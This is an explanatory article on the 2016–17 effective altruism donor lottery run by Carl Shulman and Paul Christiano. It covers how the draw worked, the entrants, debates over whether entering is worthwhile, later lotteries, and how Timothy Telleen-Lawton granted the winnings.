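# The First Effective Altruism Donor Lottery (2016–17)

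## What the first donor lottery was and how the draw was run

In a donor lottery, each donor exchanges a gift for a proportional chance to direct a larger sum to charity. For example, if Ann gives $1,000, Ben $3,000 and Chloe $6,000, they pool the money and draw one winner, with Ann having a 10% chance, Ben 30% and Chloe 60%. The winner decides which charities receive the $10,000 and keeps none of it. A 10% chance of directing $10,000 averages out to the $1,000 Ann put in, but if she wins, she has enough money to direct that careful research is worth her time.

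The first donor lottery in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and time, took place in the winter of 2016–17. Carl Shulman, a researcher, and Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, organised it. Both advised Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker close to the movement. They advertised a prize of $100,000. Eighteen people entered, and the pot, the sum the winner directs, came to $45,650. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won it on 15 January 2017.

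The money went through Christiano's donor-advised fund at Vanguard Charitable. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose holder recommends grants. The charity that sponsors the account legally owns the money and normally follows the recommendations. Entrants gave to the fund in return for a chance in the draw, and could deduct the gift on that year's taxes.

### Where the idea came from

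Shulman devised the method and then asked Christiano to provide the fund. Christiano accepted the entrants and sorted out the logistics as problems came up.

By then Shulman had been writing about the idea for almost three years. Shulman's *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors* (2014) considered the possibility that large donors achieve more per dollar than small ones. If they do, a small donor may do more good by trading a gift for a 1/n chance of a gift n times as large. The full title suggests that such donors go to Las Vegas or Wall Street, and Shulman meant this fairly literally, since a casino bet or a financial derivative can turn $1,000 into a small chance of $100,000. Taxes and transaction costs reduce the winnings, though, and Shulman judged that they would be lowest for investments.

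In March 2016 Shulman pointed out that a bet built from derivatives takes effort to set up, which may defeat the purpose for somebody with $1,000 to give. He proposed instead a service that any donor could use. A charity would collect earmarked gifts online over a year and hold them in a donor-advised fund. At the end of the year it would use a public source of random numbers to pick one donor, with each donor's chance proportional to their contribution. That donor would recommend where the whole sum went, after a long delay for research if necessary.

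On 7 December 2016 Shulman announced a working version, with Christiano's fund in place of the charity.

### The terms, and why they changed

Shulman's *Donor lotteries* (2016), the announcement and Q&A, set the price at $1,000 for 1% of the possible outcomes of the draw. If one of an entrant's outcomes came up, Christiano would recommend $99,000 of grants at that entrant's direction. The remaining $1,000 was the haircut, a small share of the prize kept back for the donor who bears the lottery's financial risk. Christiano would send it to a charity of his choice.

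He bore the risk because he held every number that nobody bought. He was what would be called the backstop in later lotteries, meaning that he promised to cover the unsold part of a fixed pot and would direct the money himself if no entrant's number was drawn.

By January the entrants had bought 45.65% of the numbers. Under the December terms there was therefore a 45.65% chance that Christiano would have to pay out. He would have owed $99,000 against the $45,650 he had taken in, and the other $53,350 would have come from money he had meant to give elsewhere. In the remaining 54.35% of cases he would have had an extra $45,650 to direct. On average:

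0.5435 × $45,650 − 0.4565 × $53,350 ≈ $456

On average, he would gain only the 1% haircut on $45,650, but he still stood to win or lose around $50,000. A large donor funds the best opportunities first, so losing $53,350 would mean dropping grants that are probably better than the ones an extra $45,650 would buy. The haircut was meant to compensate for that difference.

One commenter asked whether the fee would shrink if effective altruists bought more of the pot. Christiano answered that $50,000 of entries would halve his risk, so he could halve the fee, and that $100,000 would let him drop it. His arithmetic is correct if risk is measured as variance per dollar sold. If entrants buy a share p of a $100,000 pot, the variance of the organiser's position is p(1 − p) × $100,000², so the variance per dollar sold is proportional to the unsold share, 1 − p. When the total looked likely to end near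 $50,000, he cut the fee to 0.5%.

Christiano then expanded the entrants' numbers to cover the whole range and reduced the prize to match (Christiano 2017, *Donor lottery details*). One entrant was now certain to win and would direct $45,650. Since Christiano no longer stood to lose anything, he charged no fee.

Shulman gave a further reason for the change in the comments on the announcement. Before anyone tried a bigger version inside an institution, the organisers wanted to learn from what happens after a draw as well as from the draw itself. But under the December terms, it was more likely than not that no entrant would win. The participants agreed to the change.

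The smaller pot did not change the expected value of a gift, since $1,000 now bought about a 2.19% chance of directing $45,650, which still averages $1,000. Christiano also offered the winner a double-or-nothing bet towards $100,000, which at fair odds would succeed 45.65% of the time. For Telleen-Lawton, the winner, who had put in $5,050, the two stages together gave an 11.06% × 45.65% = 5.05% chance of directing $100,000, the same chance his gift would have bought in December. He kept the $45,650 and allocated that.

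### The draw

Christiano divided the whole numbers from 0 to 1,099,511,627,775 into consecutive ranges, one for each of the 18 entrants, sized in proportion to their gifts. The upper limit is 16¹⁰ − 1, the largest number that ten hexadecimal digits can express. (Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, 0 to 9 and A to F.) Telleen-Lawton was first in the list and held the numbers from 0 to 121,632,721,144.5. Gregory Lewis, with $5,000, held the numbers from there to 242,061,157,921.5. The boundaries between entrants all end in .5, so no whole number could belong to two people.

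Christiano then made sure that any later change to the terms could be detected. He ran the section of his post that contained them through SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same one. He included the string in his post, said he would put it on Twitter, and invited others to keep a copy. If he had later moved a boundary to favour a friend, anyone with the string could have detected the change. He later edited the post without changing its substance, and linked to the original text so that readers could still check it against the string.

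He took the random number from a randomness beacon, a public service run by the US standards institute NIST. Every minute, the beacon published a signed, time-stamped block of 512 random bits. Each block also contained a hash of the previous one, which made it hard even for NIST to change an old value without detection. The organisers had specified in advance that they would use the first ten hexadecimal digits from noon Pacific time on 15 January 2017.

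The hexadecimal digits were 0CF7565C0F, or 55,689,239,567 in decimal. The C in second place contributes 12 × 16⁸, or 51,539,607,552, and the eight digits after it add 4,149,632,015. The number fell a little under halfway through the range assigned to Telleen-Lawton, who had about an 11% chance of winning, so he won the lottery.

Shulman's questions and answers contain a misprint. They give the sample range for a 1% chance as 0 to 10,995,116,116,278, but the upper limit should be about 10,995,116,277. The printed limit is about ten times the largest number the draw could produce, so anyone holding that range would be certain to win. The misprint had no effect because the draw used Christiano's table.

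The change of terms very probably decided who won. On the December scale, Telleen-Lawton's $5,050 would have covered the first 5.05% of the numbers, up to about 55,525,337,202. The number drawn was about 164 million higher, or 0.015% of the whole range. If the entrants had been in the same order, Lewis would have won, and the prize would have been more than twice as large. The new ranges could not have been chosen to favour anyone, because Christiano published them on 10 January and nobody could have known the beacon's output five days ahead. But the result shows why it was important to settle the terms before the number existed, and why the hash was worth the small effort it took.

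### Who entered

| Gift | Entrants | Chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| $5,050 | Timothy Telleen-Lawton | 11.1% |
| $5,000 | Gregory Lewis, Howie Lempel, Brayden McLean, Brandon Reinhart | 11.0% |
| $4,000 | Jacob Steinhardt | 8.8% |
| $2,800 | Rohin Shah | 6.1% |
| $2,500 | Helen Toner, Ian David Moss | 5.5% |
| $2,200 | Ajeya Cotra | 4.8% |
| $2,000 | Rebecca Raible, Pablo Stafforini | 4.4% |
| $500 | Nicole Ross, Aaron Gertler, Catherine Olsson, Eric Herboso, Glenn Willen | 1.1% |
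| $100 | Benjamin Hoffman | 0.2% |

Several of these people are known for work on AI. Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher who was then at Stanford. The $4,000 came from a $10,000 giving budget, according to Steinhardt's *My donations for 2016* (2016). Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* lists Toner among the staff who spent part of their time on the risks of advanced AI; she later sat on OpenAI's board. Cotra later wrote widely read forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, and Shah went on to do safety research at Google DeepMind.

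By Shulman's count, six of the 18 entrants worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or for Open Philanthropy, which was then still separating from it. One more had worked at GiveWell, and another advised Open Philanthropy, as both organisers did. Telleen-Lawton, Toner and Cotra each announced their entry in GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2016* (2016), two days after the lottery opened. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both organisations, wrote there that he liked the idea, though he did not enter.

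### What rested on trust

The beacon and the hash meant that nobody had to take the organisers' word for who had won, but payment still depended on trust. Christiano had no binding contract with the entrants, and Vanguard Charitable could legally refuse any grant he recommended, although a refusal would have been very unusual. Shulman acknowledged that the arrangement "relies on the honor system and reputation".

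Money in a donor-advised fund can only go to registered charities, so Christiano could not have pocketed it. The worst he could have done was to send the $45,650 to charities that he liked and the winner did not, breaking a public promise in front of people he knew and worked with. Shulman advised future entrants to look for an organiser with a good reputation for whom the sum is small, since such a person has little to gain by breaking the promise. The arrangement had a precedent in Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation has run since 2002. Two people stake money on a future event and the stakes go to the winner's chosen charity, though the foundation cannot legally guarantee the payment either.

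This was plenty for people in the organisers' circle, but one reader who thought the lottery a very good idea still declined to enter. "I don't really know any of you," the reader wrote, adding that finding out whether the organisers were reliable would take more time than it was worth. The reader wanted a registered charity to run a lottery every year, perhaps as a sideline of GiveWell. Another commenter suggested that people at GiveWell could vouch for Shulman and Christiano. When asked, the reader agreed that an institution's reputation is worth more than that of the individuals who work there.

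A donor lottery is supposed to save small donors time, but if a stranger has to spend an evening investigating the organiser, much of that saving is gone before the draw. Most participants in the 2016–17 lottery seem not to have needed to investigate, so the smooth running of the first draw is limited evidence of how well the method works for strangers.

### Faults, fixes and a second bet

The most troublesome practical problem was that Vanguard Charitable accepted no contribution under $5,000. Only five of the 18 entrants gave that much. At first the other donors had to find each other and pool their gifts, and Christiano assigned numbers to each person separately. One person involved worried that the inconvenience was putting people off. In GiveWell's staff post, Raible called options like this "somewhat logistically challenging" for her that year, though she joined a few days later. One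 person outside the United States wanted to enter with a sum in the high four figures but stayed out because they could not arrange a tax-deductible contribution in time.

A donation swap lets people enter without dealing with Vanguard Charitable. An entrant gives to a charity the organiser already supports, and the organiser gives that charity the same amount less and adds the money to the pot. Suppose Christiano plans to give $100,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, and an entrant gives it $500 through its ordinary donation page. Christiano then gives it $99,500 and sets aside $500 for the lottery, so the institute still receives $100,000. Shulman had sketched much the same trade in 2014, in which a small donor would give to a large donor's favourite charity in return for a 1% chance of directing $100,000.

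Swaps need an organiser who was already planning to give at least the amount swapped to a charity that small donors can easily donate to. When there is such an organiser, swaps work well enough that Christiano recommended running future lotteries entirely through them. He thought they might also work with employers' matching schemes, though this did not come up that year.

Organising the lottery and thinking it through took him three to four hours, and he expected later ones to take very little time. Entrants bought less than half of the advertised $100,000, but turnout was still higher than he had expected, which he attributed partly to novelty. He concluded that donor lotteries had been held back by the lack of someone to argue for the idea and look for people with a fund, as Shulman had done, rather than by a shortage of willing donors.

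Christiano used the beacon for one more wager. Below his post he recorded that he would owe another donor, Michael Nielsen, $60,000 to give away as Nielsen pleased if the ten digits at noon on 2 April 2017 fell between 0000000000 and 028F5C28F5. This time the upper limit was correct. It is 10,995,116,277 in decimal, which gave Nielsen a 1% chance. The fair price for that chance was $600, but Christiano did not record what Nielsen paid. The wager specified Pacific Standard Time, but California had moved to daylight time three weeks earlier, so "noon" could have meant either of two beacon values an hour apart. A later commenter asked whether Nielsen had got the money, but nobody replied, and the thread does not give the outcome.

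### The change in 2017

For the second lottery, at the end of 2017, Shulman and Christiano handed the work to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs much of the movement's infrastructure. Deere (2017) opened entries on the centre's website in *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*. Entrants who didn't know Shulman or Christiano could now rely on an institution. The legal position was much the same as before, since the centre kept the final say over grants. But it promised to do its best to follow the winner's recommendation, even for a charity outside effective altruism's usual range.

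The pot went back to a fixed $100,000, with Christiano once more as backstop. He again took on the risk he had shed in January, and the discussion under Deere's announcement gives the organisers' reasons for thinking this worthwhile. In the first lottery, as finally run, each new entrant enlarged the pot and cut everybody else's chance of winning. These effects cancel on average, but a late surge could leave people with a chance at a far larger sum than they had signed up for. Shulman pointed out that a winner can bet again if the pot is too small, but nobody can shrink a pot that has grown too big. A fixed pot also made it clear that one donor's entry has no effect on another's odds, which newcomers to the idea often misunderstood.

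If entries passed $100,000, a second block of $100,000 would open. With $150,000 of entries, the first block would be fully sold and the second half sold, so Christiano would carry risk only on the second. He did not want larger blocks because, he wrote, a gamble's downside for a donor grows roughly with the square of its size, making the risk of a $200,000 lottery about four times as bad as that of a $100,000 one.

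Adam Gleave won that second lottery. The method of drawing remained in use after both organisers stopped being directly involved. Giving What We Can, a charity that later ran such lotteries, sets out its rules in *Donor Lottery*. These rules use the same blocks and the same guarantor for unsold numbers, and take the winning number from the first ten hexadecimal digits of the NIST beacon.

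## Deciding whether to enter

On average, a donor who enters a lottery directs the same amount of money as one who gives directly. Entering is therefore worthwhile only if a large sum does more good per dollar than a small one. Let V(x) be the good a donor can do with x dollars, after subtracting the cost of deciding where to give them. A 1/n chance of directing n times as much is better than a sure gift if

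V(nx) / n − c > V(x)

where c is the cost of entering, mainly the time it takes to understand the scheme and transfer the money. If n times the money does exactly n times the good, the donor loses c and gains nothing. Entering can pay only if there are economies of scale in giving, meaning that a donor with n times the money can do more than n times the good.

Telleen-Lawton put $5,050 into a pot of $45,650, which was about 9.04 times his contribution. For entering to be worthwhile, the pot had to do at least that many times as much good in his hands as his own gift would have. That could happen because only the winner has to do research, or because some projects need a minimum sum.

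### Research that only the winner does

Suppose a donor with $5,050 would spend 20 hours choosing a charity and values an hour at $50. If they give directly, the research takes $1,000 worth of their time, about a fifth of the gift. If they enter the lottery and do the same research only after a win, which has a probability of 1/9.04, it takes about $111 worth of their time on average. Entering would have to take almost 18 hours to cancel out the $889 saving.

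The donor saves this much even if they would pick the same charity either way, but a winner also has more reason to do further research. Spending $1,000 of time on a $5,050 gift is worthwhile only if it makes the gift about 20% more effective, while a $45,650 gift needs an improvement of only 2.2%. A winner might spend 100 hours, worth $5,000, but after accounting for the chance of losing, the average is $553, a little more than half of what a direct donor spends.

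Benjamin Hoffman, who entered with $100 to support the idea, gave a similar example, measured in years of healthy life. In Hoffman's *Claim explainer* (2016), a donor spends five hours finding a charity that adds a healthy year for $250, so that $5,000 buys 20 years. On average, a 10% chance of directing $50,000 also buys 20 years but takes only half an hour. If the winner instead spends ten hours and finds a charity that is 10% better, the averages become 22 years and one hour.

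Hoffman made these numbers up, and the result depends heavily on how much research the donor would otherwise do. Somebody who sends $5,050 to GiveWell's top recommendation every December after ten minutes' thought saves almost no time by entering. For that donor, the case for entering depends on whether they would choose better after a win. A blogger commented on Hoffman's post that a lottery would save them no time either, because they were already researching charities to write about them, and that readers would probably find a direct gift more convincing than a lottery ticket.

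### Projects with a minimum size

William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, once described a good opportunity to give that he thought was too large for him. A charity needed a programme manager, and he doubted that paying 1/50 of the cost would do 1/50 of the good. Shulman answered that such a donor can exchange the gift for a 1/50 chance of paying the whole cost.

This helps only when other donors won't make up the difference. Charities already pool small gifts, and if enough people are contributing towards a salary, each gift has some chance of being the one that completes it. Hoffman's example therefore assumes that the project has already failed to raise the money from others, and that the donor has good reason to think they were mistaken. Such a reason is hard to find, because a failed fundraiser is usually some evidence against the project.

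A larger gift may also persuade a charity to spend time answering questions. But the same blogger reported that medium-sized charities will often talk to someone giving $1,000 to $5,000. Twelve of the 18 entrants in the first lottery gave at least $2,000, so perhaps many of them could have had those conversations without winning.

### When a sure gift is better

Shulman gave an example that goes the other way. A charity with a budget of $50,000 might well prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. To put numbers on this, suppose that the good the charity does grows with the logarithm of its budget, so that each doubling adds the same amount:

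- A sure $10,000 raises the budget to $60,000, a gain of ln(60/50) ≈ 0.182.
- A 10% chance of $100,000 gives 0.1 × ln(150/50) ≈ 0.110.

The lottery does only about 60% as much good. A donor who won could give the charity $10,000 and spend the rest elsewhere, but nine times out of ten the donor would lose and the charity would get nothing from them. Shulman suggested that a charity's supporters could hold a lottery among themselves, so that the winner is certain to be somebody who knows and likes the charity.

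Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, had previously seen little to gain or lose from entering. After reading more of Shulman's arguments, he decided that entering was probably a good idea for many small donors, though he still saw reasons to keep some money back. A donor can promise a young charity support for several years, which helps it hire, but cannot easily promise money that depends on a draw. People who work in a field also sometimes notice small opportunities they can fund at once, without taking up a large funder's time. Shulman agreed, but pointed out that if these opportunities are often larger than one person's budget, a few of these people could pool their money.

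### What the other entrants would fund

Many people hesitate to enter because they might end up paying for a stranger's bad choice. Suppose ten people put in $10,000 each. An entrant has a 90% chance of losing $10,000 to somebody else's favourite charity and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of other people's money:

0.9 × (−$10,000) + 0.1 × $90,000 = $0

On average, no money moves from the entrant's causes to anyone else's. Hoffman proposed that donors imagine all the other entrants want to buy sports cars, and enter only if they would accept the same odds from a casino. This test also guards against double counting. If every entrant counted the good that other winners do as a benefit of entering, together they would claim credit for more money than is in the pot.

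Some winners may feel that they owe something to the people who lost. One commenter on Hoffman's post showed that acting on this feeling need not change what each person's causes receive on average. If two people put in $1 each, and whoever wins spends a quarter of the $2 on the other's causes, the average is still $1. The arrangement is unfair only if just one of them would share the winnings.

There are exceptions, because the same amount of money does not always do the same amount of good. Enlarging the pot does damage if another entrant would fund something harmful and could do so more effectively with a larger sum. This was possible in the first lottery, where each entry enlarged the pot, but not in the later ones, where the pot was fixed.

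Entrants' choices may also be correlated. If several people who support the same small charity all enter, its income may depend on a single draw, and the logarithmic example shows why that can be harmful. If the pot is still growing, n can also change after people have paid.

When most of the numbers go unsold, the winner mainly directs the backstop's money. A commenter on Kuhn and Baka's *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2022) concluded that entrants should ask whether they would choose better than this large and presumably careful donor. Lorenzo Buonanno, who had won a $500,000 lottery, replied that the backstop also receives the entrants' money when they lose, so on average neither side gains money at the other's expense. Buonanno was right about the money, and a winner who trusts the backstop's judgement can always ask it to choose where to donate.

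### Matching a large funder, and beating it

On 31 December 2016, two weeks before the draw, Shulman published a longer piece, *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. In it, he argued that donors who care only about the average result can do at least as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy, which had a professional staff and access to about $10 billion from the foundation Good Ventures. Some people in effective altruism thought that small donors had to accept doing less.

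Funging means that a large donor cuts its own grant because a small donor has given to the same charity. Suppose Open Philanthropy is about to give a charity $500,000. A small donor gives the charity $5,050 and asks Open Philanthropy to cut its grant to $494,950. If Open Philanthropy agrees, the charity receives the same total, and Open Philanthropy has $5,050 more to spend on whatever it would otherwise have been unable to fund. Each dollar from the small donor then does as much good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar.

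A small donor can do at least this well without a lottery, so a lottery is worth entering only if it offers something better.

Shulman thought a donor could do better than the last dollar of a very large fund, which may do much less good than the first. More research will improve the fund's later grants, but by then it will have taken many of the best opportunities. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold increase in a field's funding cuts the value of a further dollar by 90%, and a hundredfold increase cuts it by 99%. Somebody who funds a small field early can therefore do better than the fund's last dollar, if there is some reason the fund hasn't got there first.

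He suggested several such reasons:

- **Reputation.** A controversial grant can harm everything else a large funder does, while a small donor has less to lose.
- **Independence.** A charity with a single funder may hesitate to displease it, and may collapse if the funder leaves.
- **Values.** A donor may give more weight to animals or future generations than the large funder does.
- **Time.** Shulman estimated that Open Philanthropy allocated well over $1,000 for each hour its staff worked, so a smaller donor could examine each dollar more closely.

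The argument about time is weaker than it looks for the first lottery. A winner who spent 20 hours on $45,650 would allocate about $2,280 an hour, and would need 46 hours to bring that rate down to about $1,000. Open Philanthropy's staff also had more experience. The lottery also doesn't guarantee independence, since a winner who pays for an entire small project becomes its only funder. The arguments from reputation and values are stronger because they hold even if the winner is no better at research.

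As evidence, Shulman cited a fund he had advised, which Nick Beckstead had run with an anonymous donor since 2012. Beckstead also recommended grants for Open Philanthropy. The fund supported several organisations in effective altruism and catastrophic risk years before Open Philanthropy entered those areas. Shulman acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's later arrival did not prove that the early grants had done more good per dollar than its last dollar would. Beckstead and the donor also met every three weeks and knew the field well, so their record is weak evidence of how a randomly drawn donor would do. Beckstead reported that equally promising and neglected opportunities had become harder to find since Open Philanthropy arrived.

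Shulman put the best scale for a donor somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million. The pot of $45,650 was below that range, although a winner could have bet again to reach it.

### Experts, elections and chance

A small donor can already benefit from other people's research by following GiveWell's recommendations or giving to EA Funds, a group of funds whose managers choose grants in their own fields. Hoffman compared GiveWell to a donor lottery whose founders had declared themselves the winners in advance. Relying on these experts saves a lot of time, but donors still have to work out whether the experts share their values. For example, GiveWell's published analyses of its recommended charities did not consider effects on animals or future generations.

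A lottery winner can still defer to GiveWell, but has more reason to check first. After winning, Buonanno asked knowledgeable people about the various funds and evaluators, and concluded that one of those funds or evaluators had probably been unreliable at the time. "I definitely might have donated to it otherwise," Buonanno wrote. But Buonanno also admitted to being extremely biased about lotteries, and to having learned basic ideas such as population ethics only after winning. The prize encouraged useful study, but the $500,000 had gone to someone who still needed that study.

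Picking someone at random to choose grants may seem odd if some people are better at it than others. In *Alternatives to donor lotteries*, Belfield (2021) considered several other schemes, including letting donors elect the person who allocates the money. He also saw advantages in chance, which could bring in people outside the usual circles and lead to grants that a small group would overlook. He tentatively preferred giving everyone above a minimum donation an equal chance, within a pool devoted to one cause.

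One commenter replied that a donor lottery isn't really a way for a group to govern its money. The commenter would have been just as happy to buy a 5% chance of $100,000 from an ordinary lottery for $5,000, and the other entrants were merely a convenience. Each entrant still controls the same amount on average, whereas somebody in the minority in an election may never control anything. A donor who already knows a better judge can give that person the money instead. Holden Karnofsky preferred this when he had somebody suitable in mind, though he noted that the other person could then enter the lottery.

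### Practice and conversation

Jeff Kaufman, a prominent donor in the movement, accepted the arithmetic but had never entered. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022), he argued that a lottery makes giving harder to explain. If a friend asks where you gave this year, your answer is a 1% chance of directing $1 million. The friend may think you gambled your donation away, and still doesn't know where to give. Kaufman thought the loss of these conversations probably outweighed the benefit of better research.

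The drawbacks of entering only have to outweigh a fairly small benefit. If a winner's research makes the pot 20% more effective, a $5,050 entry gains the equivalent of about $1,010 on average. Most donors probably don't inspire that much extra giving by talking about one year's donation, but someone as well known as Kaufman might.

Donors can also split their money. Christiano, replying to Kaufman, suggested giving perhaps 10% directly. A donor with $5,050 would give $505 to a charity they can discuss and put $4,545 into the lottery, keeping most of the gain from entering. This also addresses the worry that people who always enter lotteries will get no practice at choosing charities, although they may not think much about where to give $505. Buonanno preferred an even split for most people.

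Kaufman's own experience is harder to dismiss. He had once given enough each year to be in much the same position as a lottery winner, but he did little extra research, and the research he did changed nothing. Christiano replied that in the two cases he knew best, winners had made very different grants than they would have otherwise. Each man was relying on evidence from no more than two donors.

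Kaufman thought the case for lotteries had been stronger in 2016, when fewer people worked full time on working out where effective altruists should give. Christiano disagreed. He guessed that the money and the time spent allocating it had both grown about fourfold, and small donors still had to decide which experts to trust.

### Whether it is worth the effort

In February 2025, *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2025) was more critical. It argued that EA Funds does the same job better, because its managers are chosen for their ability and gain experience each year, while each lottery starts again with a new person. It also argued that a random effective altruist probably couldn't beat a fund manager after 40 hours of research, and that 500 hours might be enough but is a lot of time to spend on a grant of $100,000 to $200,000.

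At $50 an hour, 500 hours cost $25,000. With a $200,000 pot, the winner would have to beat the fund by 12.5% to justify that cost. With the first lottery's $45,650 pot, the figure would be 55%.

Neel Nanda replied that the winner doesn't have to outperform anyone. He would gladly take a 10% chance of ten times the money and give it as he would have given the smaller sum, because he would do the same good on average with a tenth of the effort. The author conceded that a winner could always give to EA Funds, but knew of no evidence that any had, and worried that winners would overestimate their own ability.

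Nanda's argument seems right for donors who would otherwise spend many hours on the decision. It hardly applies to those who would have given to EA Funds without much thought, and the author's comparison matters most for them.

### Participation after the first lottery

Giving What We Can lists 16 draws after the first lottery:

| Draw | Pots |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | $100,000 |
| January 2019 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
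| January 2020 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2021 | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2022 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| January 2023 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| January 2024 | $100,000 |
| January 2025 | $200,000 |

These pots add up to $7.42 million, but entrants put in far less than that. In January 2023 the backstop held 74% of the numbers for the $100,000 pot and 96.6% for the $2 million pot, so entrants had put about $26,000 into the smaller pot and $68,000 into the larger. No entrant won any of the three pots that year.

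In the last draw, 21 donors gave $108,577.65 towards a pot of $200,000, according to an update under *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2024). The average gift was about $5,170, roughly twice the average in the first lottery. But the draw attracted only three more donors than the first lottery's 18, even though eight years had passed and a charity's website had replaced Christiano's fund. Christiano had expected the idea to grow once entering became easier, but the difficulty of entering was evidently not the main obstacle.

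Giving What We Can stopped running the lottery in April 2025. *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) put the total winnings since 2018 at $4.7 million. The charity said it wanted to concentrate on persuading people to pledge part of their income. It offered the lottery's source code to anyone who would take over, and had begun discussing a handover with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

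Nobody appears to have taken it on. *Announcing the 2025 Effective Altruism Donor Lottery* (Griffes, 2025) was almost certainly a joke, since it was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 April and promised the winner a marble bust of a leading effective altruist. When a reader asked in December 2025 whether there would be a lottery that year, Buonanno replied that Giving What We Can would not run one, but that people could organise their own, as they had the first time. As of June 2026, the forum's topic page, *Donor lotteries*, listed no new one.

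## Choosing grants with the winnings

If Telleen-Lawton had had only his own $5,050 to give, he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. With $45,650, he wrote in *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020), he looked for projects that would act noticeably differently because of his money. Well-known charities no longer satisfied him, because Open Philanthropy and other large funders already seemed to be meeting their needs. He searched for a little over three years and made two grants, $25,000 to a Czech effective altruism group and $23,500 to a pandemic forecasting project.

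### A year's staff for a Czech group

In October 2017 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning and decision-making, hired Telleen-Lawton as an instructor for two workshops near Prague. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA), a volunteer group about a year old, hosted the workshops and handled almost everything except the teaching, which CFAR did. For each workshop, CZEA found a venue that met fairly narrow specifications, and housed, fed and transported about 30 participants and 10 staff.

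Telleen-Lawton gave his reasons for supporting CZEA in a comment under *Donor lottery details*. The workshops had some minor problems but went better than he and most of the CFAR staff he asked had expected from a first-time crew. At least one instructor thought CZEA had done better than CFAR usually did in the Bay Area, where a paid employee generally ran operations. Telleen-Lawton found CZEA's leaders observant, self-critical and dedicated, but less well connected to possible funders than equally talented people elsewhere.

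CZEA also lost its director that October, when Jan Kleňha, who had run the group for almost no pay, left for a paid job. Telleen-Lawton believed Kleňha had worked roughly full time, while the group's own history, *Introducing Czech Association for Effective Altruism*, puts it at about half time. Telleen-Lawton expected CZEA to become much less effective without a replacement and thought only a lack of money kept it from hiring one. CZEA itself called its failure to raise enough money the biggest mistake of its growth.

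The history also explains why one paid person would matter so much. CZEA found that seven volunteers who each give a tenth of their working week, plus a coordinator who gives three tenths, are considerably more efficient than ten such volunteers. Both groups put in the hours of one full-time job, but the ten volunteers spend much of their time coordinating with each other.

CZEA estimated that $20,000 would be enough to hire leadership for a year. That was realistic in Prague, where by its account a mathematician with a PhD might earn about $15,000 a year in research. At that rate, Telleen-Lawton's original $5,050 would have paid for only three months, a short time to offer someone considering a job. CZEA expected the new staff to raise the money for their own salaries after the first year.

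He planned to give $21,000, allowing $1,000 for the cost of getting the money to the Czech Republic through another nonprofit. In January 2018 CZEA reported that the organisation willing to pass the money on charged 8% on transfers under $25,000 and 5% on larger ones:

| Transfer | Fee | CZEA receives |
|---|---|---|
| $21,000 | $1,680 | $19,320 |
| $25,000 | $1,250 | $23,750 |

The larger transfer was cheaper in absolute terms. CZEA asked the organisation for a discount. When it refused, CZEA suggested that Telleen-Lawton send $25,000 and take about $5,000 back. In the end he gave the full $25,000.

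CZEA at first split the director's work between two people, one working about 15 hours a week on strategy and fundraising and the other about 30 hours on volunteers and meetups. It gave itself three months to find a permanent director.

### A gamble on pandemic forecasts

Two years after the draw, Telleen-Lawton still had nearly half the winnings. He considered putting that money into the 2019 donor lottery but decided against it. In late April 2020 a friend and colleague, Elizabeth Garrett, told him about Epidemic Forecasting (EpiFor), a new project that combined epidemic models with the judgement of skilled forecasters to advise governments on COVID-19.

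He thought it likely that nothing would come of it, but considered it an excellent gamble. If it worked, it might help governments save lives, especially governments that could not afford good forecasts. It might also show what forecasting could do, and give effective altruists quick feedback on whether they could do better than standard experts. He already thought highly of the people involved.

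His case for the grant was mostly about speed. EpiFor was already making decisions that depended on whether it had money. An early commitment would let it hire and train more software engineers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, and move from part-time volunteers to full-time salaried staff. The movement's larger funders seemed to have fixed funding cycles and might take much longer. He thought gaining even one week early in a pandemic could be quite valuable. He committed the remaining $23,500 and added some of his own money.

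### The cost of waiting

The two grants total $48,500, or $2,850 more than the pot, because the money had grown by almost $3,000 while Telleen-Lawton was deciding. He thought it would have grown by at least $5,000 more if he had kept it in an index fund of large American companies until February 2020, as he did with most of his own savings. He called not doing so his clearest mistake.

His estimate looks about right, or even low. The S&P 500 index rose about 40% between the draw and the end of January 2020. At that rate, the $20,650 left after the CZEA grant would alone have gained about $8,300, over $5,000 more than the whole pot earned. The missed growth would have paid for about three more months of CZEA's staff.

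Telleen-Lawton acknowledged that the delay might have been a significant drawback. The size of the prize caused part of the delay, since he could have given $5,050 to a familiar charity within weeks. On the other hand, EpiFor did not exist before 2020, and he thought its work was more valuable than what another lottery entry would have achieved on average. But he could not have known in 2019 that such a project was coming, and he admitted that staying out of that year's lottery had not been an obvious choice. The good outcome therefore only weakly supports waiting as a policy.

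### What the CZEA grant paid for

The $25,000 was the largest donation CZEA had received, about twice the size of the next largest. It directly paid for about a year of staff time. Based on conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the group's leaders, Telleen-Lawton estimated that CZEA would otherwise have needed at least eight more months to get paid staff. He believed the extra time made it easier to get funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism and others, and to expand several projects.

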